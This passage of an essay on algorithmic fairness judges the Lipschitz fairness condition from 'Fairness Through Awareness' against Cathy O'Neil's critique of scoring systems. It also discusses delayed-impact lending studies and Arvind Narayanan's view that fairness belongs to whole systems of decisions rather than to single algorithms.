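None of the American or European rules described above requires a lender to satisfy Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition. If a regulator adopted it, some of the harms O'Neil describes would become much harder to cause, but others would continue as before. The table optimistically assumes that the regulator has found a sensible metric.

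| Harm | Effect of the condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Limits it | The metric is public, but the lender's rule can stay secret |
| Bad proxies | Prevents some | A proxy can't separate people whom the metric counts as identical |
| Arbitrary error | Limits it | Similar people get similar chances, but the rule may be wrong about all of them |
| Feedback loops | Silent | The condition covers one decision at one time |
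| Scale | Silent | It covers one classifier, however many firms use it |
| Damage | Silent | It compares people's chances and ignores how bad the outcomes are |

### Secrecy, proxies and mistakes

An applicant could learn from a public metric who counts as similar to her, but not whom the lender prefers or why it refused her. Dwork and colleagues remark that explaining decisions "seems quite difficult" in general, and that redundant encodings make it harder.

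"Fairness through awareness" makes the remark while describing a trick it calls reverse tokenism. A black applicant complains that a bank refused her because of her race, and the bank points to a white applicant with a far better record whom it also refused. The bank has sacrificed one excellent customer so that it can answer every such complaint. The Lipschitz condition rules this out, since the bank would have to treat the white applicant much like others with excellent records. The condition therefore prevents the bank from using this false explanation, but doesn't require it to give the true one.

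Dwork and colleagues also mention that a website could give users more control by letting them choose from a menu of metrics, each of which protects certain attributes. They had not worked out whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. If two people choose different metrics, it isn't obvious which one should limit how differently they are treated.

The condition is most useful against bad proxies. In November 2010 the Wall Street Journal reported that life insurers were experimenting with data on food purchases and exercise to find applicants who looked healthy enough to skip blood and urine tests. Under a metric based on actual health, two equally healthy people must have the same chance of skipping the tests, whatever they buy. The insurer can't be sure in advance that it meets this condition, because it doesn't know who is equally healthy until it tests them.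 But an auditor could test a sample of applicants and check whether equally healthy people had been treated differently because of what they bought.

The formal condition works only if the metric doesn't rely on the proxy. A school district that measured the distance between teachers by their value-added scores could still keep one good teacher and fire another.

The condition also limits the harm from small errors. Suppose a clerical error lowers an applicant's credit score from 665 to 655. With a cut-off of 660, she loses the loan. Under the earlier lottery between 600 and 700, the error lowers her chance of getting it by ten percentage points. Large errors can still do serious harm. If the bureau confuses an applicant with someone who went bankrupt and takes 100 points off her score, her chance can fall from 100 percent to zero.

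The condition also does not require the lender to be right. If a lender swaps every applicant's chance of approval with her chance of refusal, the differences between applicants stay the same size. Any rule that satisfies the condition therefore still satisfies it when reversed, even if it now favors the people least likely to repay. In her Cato Unbound essay, O'Neil asks for a monitor that counts a model's errors and shows how they are distributed across the population, which the condition does not provide.

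### One decision at a time

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "decidedly 'local,'" which is the limit that matters most for O'Neil's other complaints. They cite the economist Catarina Calsamiglia, who distinguishes equality of opportunity in a whole life from the "local" problems that policymakers face, such as how to admit students or design a tax. Their work is local in this sense and also in its definition of fairness. They also quote H. Peyton Young's remark that nothing like the market's invisible hand combines such local decisions into a just society.

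The formal condition does not prevent the harm O'Neil attributes to scale. Lenders that each satisfy the condition can still be unfair in combination, and a single score can satisfy it while shutting the same person out everywhere.

The condition also doesn't limit how much harm a system does. A lender that charges everyone a ruinous interest rate treats similar people identically, so it satisfies the condition. The harm can also fall on only one group. If the metric measures income, rich and poor people are far apart, so the for-profit colleges that O'Neil criticized could aim their advertisements entirely at the poor without violating the condition. The hostile advertisement that drove away most of one group satisfied it for the same reason, as did the lender with a 40-point gap in approval rates.

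The formal condition does not prevent feedback loops, because it has no term for what happens after a decision. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, replying to O'Neil, gives the example of a recidivism score that lengthens a convict's sentence. The convict spends more years among criminals while his job skills decay, so he becomes more likely to reoffend, as the score predicted. Sanchez thinks the remedy is shorter sentences for everyone, not a better way of deciding who gets the long ones. Under the Lipschitz condition, two similar convicts would get similar chances of a long sentence, and both could leave prison more likely to reoffend.

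He also doubts that regulators could catch such loops by reviewing software in advance, because loops usually come from many institutions acting over time. The warning applies to O'Neil as well as to Dwork's group. A regulator who inspected only an employer's use of credit scores would miss the lender whose next decision depends on whether the applicant got the job.

### Where O'Neil and the computer scientists agree

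Despite these gaps, Dwork and colleagues share O'Neil's distrust of the institution that does the scoring. They write of their "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor" and do not let it do the classifying. Like O'Neil, they also think that deleting race from the data is no protection.

O'Neil and Dwork's group also agree that engineers shouldn't settle moral questions in private. O'Neil proposes a conversation about rules and morals that everyone can join, and a separate technical one that follows its conclusions. Dwork's group similarly proposes a public metric that anyone can criticize and a program that enforces it. Neither tells the public what to conclude. O'Neil says she is not "the arbiter of truth", and the Lipschitz condition works mathematically with any metric.

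"Fairness Through Awareness" presents its guarantee partly as a benefit to companies, since it "frees the vendor from regulatory concerns." O'Neil, by contrast, wants more regulation, and she uses formal research to argue for it. Her Cato essay cites a paper by Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote "Fairness Through Awareness", and others, which calculates how much profit a lender gives up under various fairness constraints. She concludes that no company will give up this profit alone, because its competitors would gain an advantage. If a law imposed the same constraints on all of them, they could compete on service instead.

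The constraints in that research compare groups, so O'Neil was not endorsing the Lipschitz condition, but her argument applies equally to it. In the earlier example with three loan applicants, the condition cost the lender three quarters of its profit, and few lenders would accept that loss voluntarily.

### When equal lending lowers credit scores

Hardt soon helped to show that such constraints can hurt the people they are meant to help. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a fairness rule. They thank O'Neil in the acknowledgements for discussing an earlier version.

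In their model, a bank lends to applicants above a cut-off, which can differ between two groups. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower one. Their simulations add 75 points for repayment and take away 150 for default. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p)

This is zero when p is two thirds, so anyone less likely to repay can expect the loan to lower her score. The bank has a different break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to

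p − 4(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 80 percent. A bank that only wants profit will therefore refuse everyone below 80 percent, and its loans will raise borrowers' scores on average. A rule that makes it lend more can help at first, by reaching people between 67 and 80 percent, and then do harm.

Suppose a group has 100 applicants. The chance of repaying is 90 percent for 25 of them, 70 percent for another 25, and 50 percent for the other 50.

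| Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the applicants at 90 percent | +13.1 points |
| The applicants at 90 and 70 percent | +15.0 points |
| Everyone | −3.8 points |

Statistical parity can lead a bank to lend even to the applicants in the last row of the table. Liu and colleagues set the population at 18 percent black and 82 percent white. Suppose the group in the table is the black one, and that every white applicant has a 95 percent chance of repaying. Under parity, each black applicant the bank refuses forces it to refuse about 4.6 white ones. If it earns $1 on each repaid loan, it expects to lose $1.50 on a black applicant with a 50 percent chance of repaying, but to make about $3.40 on the 4.6 white applicants together. It therefore lends to everybody, and the black group's average score falls. If the group were smaller, the bank would accept even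 larger expected losses on loans to it, because each refusal would force it to refuse more white applicants.

Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. Parity lowered the black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit. A bank that loses more on each default is stricter with everyone, so it can equalize approval rates without lending as freely. Liu and colleagues also tested equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of the borrowers in each group who would repay. That rule never lowered the black group's average score in these simulations, although they prove that it can in other cases.

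Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed values for the gains and penalties. They also assumed that refusing a loan does no harm, which makes the bank that lends least look better than it should. And if the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, parity does harm in fewer situations, because some of the extra loans go to people who can repay them. So the result depends on whether the credit records can be trusted, as did the choice between parity and the Lipschitz condition.

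They propose a more direct alternative, in which the bank decides how much profit it is willing to lose and then raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can within that budget. With a large enough budget, the bank would stop at the second row of the table.

They did not test the Lipschitz condition, but it can do similar damage in the same example. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their chances of repaying. The bank would do best to approve every white applicant, so the condition would require it to give black applicants with a 90, 70 or 50 percent chance of repaying at least a 95, 75 or 55 percent chance of a loan, respectively, and it would give them no more than that minimum. Black applicants' average score would rise by 3.6 points, compared with 13.1 if the bank were free to maximize its profit. More than half of the black applicants with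 a 50 percent chance of repaying would get a loan that they should expect to regret. The condition makes the bank distribute loans more evenly, but it does not take into account whether a loan is good for the person who gets it.

### What later studies found

Liu and colleagues' result started a line of research on the long-term effects of fairness rules, and the later findings are less discouraging. In the example above, a borrower at the bank's break-even point can expect her score to rise by 30 points. A bank that lent to people slightly below that point would lose very little now and might get much better applicants later.

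*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when giving fairness more weight can also benefit the lender. It compares lenders that give different weights to fairness and to their own losses, after the loans have changed the borrowers. One version of fairness tries to help the worse-off group without lowering anybody's approval rate. Under this version, giving fairness too little weight is a mistake even on the lender's own terms if a loan at the break-even point leaves members of that group in a state less costly to the lender than a refusal would. A higher weight would have been at least as good for both sides, and better for one of them. In tests on credit-score data, small weights were mistakes of this kind.

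This qualifies O'Neil's claim that fairness generally costs money, but a case for a law remains. In the model, applicants whose scores improve return to the same lender. In a competitive market, a borrower whose score has risen by 30 points may take her next loan from another bank, so each bank has a reason to let its rivals make the first loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender judging itself by the accuracy of its decisions can score better by that measure when applicants become less able to repay, because refusing them is then less often a mistake. Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that borrowers are doing well.

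*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators should look at borrowers' wealth as well as the lender's decisions. The study simulated a loan market in which people who repay grow richer and people who see their group refused apply less often. Software learned to lend in this market by trial and error. When trained to approve equally creditworthy people at equal rates, it met that goal early and then behaved much like a lender seeking only profit. Between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When trained to reduce the wealth gap between the groups, the software closed it, served nearly everyone and kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

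However, borrowers in this simulation lose nothing when they default, so the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about can't occur. The result therefore probably makes generous lending look better than it is. The finding about women is more useful, because a lender that drives people away stops collecting the evidence that could show it was wrong about them.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) identifies conditions under which no policy for choosing borrowers can reduce inequality without harming the better-off group. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which rules requiring equal results left everyone worse off, including the protected group, because they gave firms less reason to make their models accurate.

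Still, a formal definition can take account of time if somebody supplies the data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm called ELF that does this. The user chooses a tolerance, say 5 percent, and the chance that ELF returns a model with an unfair long-term effect stays below it. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate later effects from records of what happened to people after earlier decisions. Those records are hard to get. A bank knows whether a borrower repaid, but it may never learn whether the loan helped her keep a job.

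### A fair algorithm in an unfair system

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that better definitions of fairness won't solve the main problem. He thinks fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, including the institution, the people it judges and the society around them, so it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair. Narayanan wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Hardt and Solon Barocas, and describes the five years it took as an "exercise in disillusionment".

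Narayanan's best example is automated hiring. Some employers use software to grade applicants on games, such as those made by pymetrics, or on recorded answers to questions with no interviewer present. Employers mostly use these tools for badly paid jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who design them. Narayanan thinks making people's prospects depend on performing for a machine demeans them, and this falls mainly on people with low incomes. None of the dozens of fairness definitions can be used to detect this disparity, because each covers only the people inside a single system.

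This objection applies O'Neil's remark about machines processing the masses to the mathematics. It succeeds against the Lipschitz condition, because the condition compares call-center applicants only with each other and leaves out the engineer who got a conversation with a manager. Someone could define a measure that covers both, such as the share of applicants in each income group who ever speak to a person, but a vendor that audits its own product would have no reason to calculate it.

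Narayanan connects the mistake to what Andrew Selbst and colleagues called the "framing trap" in 2019, in which researchers set aside the organization that uses an algorithm because the remaining problem is easier to state and solve. *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg's 2022 survey of 58 critical works, lists this kind of abstraction among nine recurring complaints. It also cites Mitchell and colleagues' list of assumptions that mathematical approaches commonly make, one of which is that refusing a loan to a person who would have repaid it does the same harm to everyone. A refusal may be a nuisance to someone with savings but leave someone else without the car she needs to get to work.

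Examining a score alone can miss inequality that arises from how people use it. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than black ones. According to research by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more racially biased than judges' own decisions. Within any one county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. A score that satisfied the Lipschitz condition could have had the same effect, because the condition's guarantee no longer holds once a judge combines the score with something else.

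Narayanan thinks that people who look for bias overlook another harm, the lack of a right to appeal. In the 2010s the Netherlands used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. He notes that such systems often rely on flawed data and offer no appeal. Treating similar families similarly would not have helped a family that could not correct its record.

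He also thinks much of the argument about definitions is political. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Scholars can invent a definition that requires Amazon to close all of this gap, half of it or none. Narayanan wants the public to decide how much responsibility a company has for past injustice. That is a good objection to experts who present their choice of definition as neutral, but citizens could have this argument over a public metric.

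### What a formal definition is good for

Some of Narayanan's own evidence shows why definitions are worth having. He mentions reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting who tested Retorio, a tool that grades applicants' videos. The same video got a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant or put glasses on her. He cites this as a sign that the tool doesn't work, but it is also a test of the Lipschitz condition. If the bookshelf is irrelevant to the job, the videos with and without it are at distance zero and should get the same result. The reporters didn't have to know how Retorio calculated its scores, so Retorio could not dismiss the test by saying its method was a trade secret.

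An outsider can show that a secret system treats near-identical people differently by changing one detail and watching the result. This is the most practical answer to O'Neil's complaint about opacity. Lotteries make the test harder, because two similar people can get different results by luck. An auditor would have to submit each application about 600 times to reliably tell a 60 percent chance from a 52 percent one. Someone with access to the software could do that easily, but no ordinary applicant could.

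Sanchez adds that algorithms have a political advantage. When thousands of managers each discriminate a little, the discrimination is hard to prove or stop. If they all use one algorithm trained on their decisions, critics can focus on that algorithm, and its owner can correct it. He warns that if rules make algorithms too troublesome, employers may return to human judgment, where the same bias is harder to see. So the scale that O'Neil fears also makes a bad model easier to find and fix, as long as someone outside the company can test it.

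With a precise definition, we can also see what a claim of fairness leaves out. The condition D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) compares two people using one classifier and one metric. It has no term for whether the decision was correct, how the outcome affects the person, what other firms decide or what happens next year. If a bank says its lending satisfies the condition, a critic knows that these questions are still open and can ask to see the metric. The critic couldn't tell whether the bank had broken a general promise to treat customers fairly, because such a promise doesn't define fair treatment.

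The danger is that companies will advertise the part they have proved and keep quiet about the rest. Narayanan says hiring vendors already publicize bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether their tools predict job performance. Weinberg describes an older case in which civil-rights and feminist activists objected to how American insurers classified people by risk, and the industry presented fairness as a technical matter of accurate prediction. The argument moved away from whether insurers should classify people that way at all.

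Narayanan and his co-authors concluded in their textbook that fairness measures are useful as diagnostics but should not be treated as constraints to satisfy. For the Lipschitz condition, this would mean using it to find suspicious cases and then investigating the institution behind them. This advice is sensible for a researcher but perhaps too cautious for a regulator, who often needs a numerical target to enforce. One of the few successes Narayanan lists is Meta's system for housing advertisements, built under a settlement with numerical targets.
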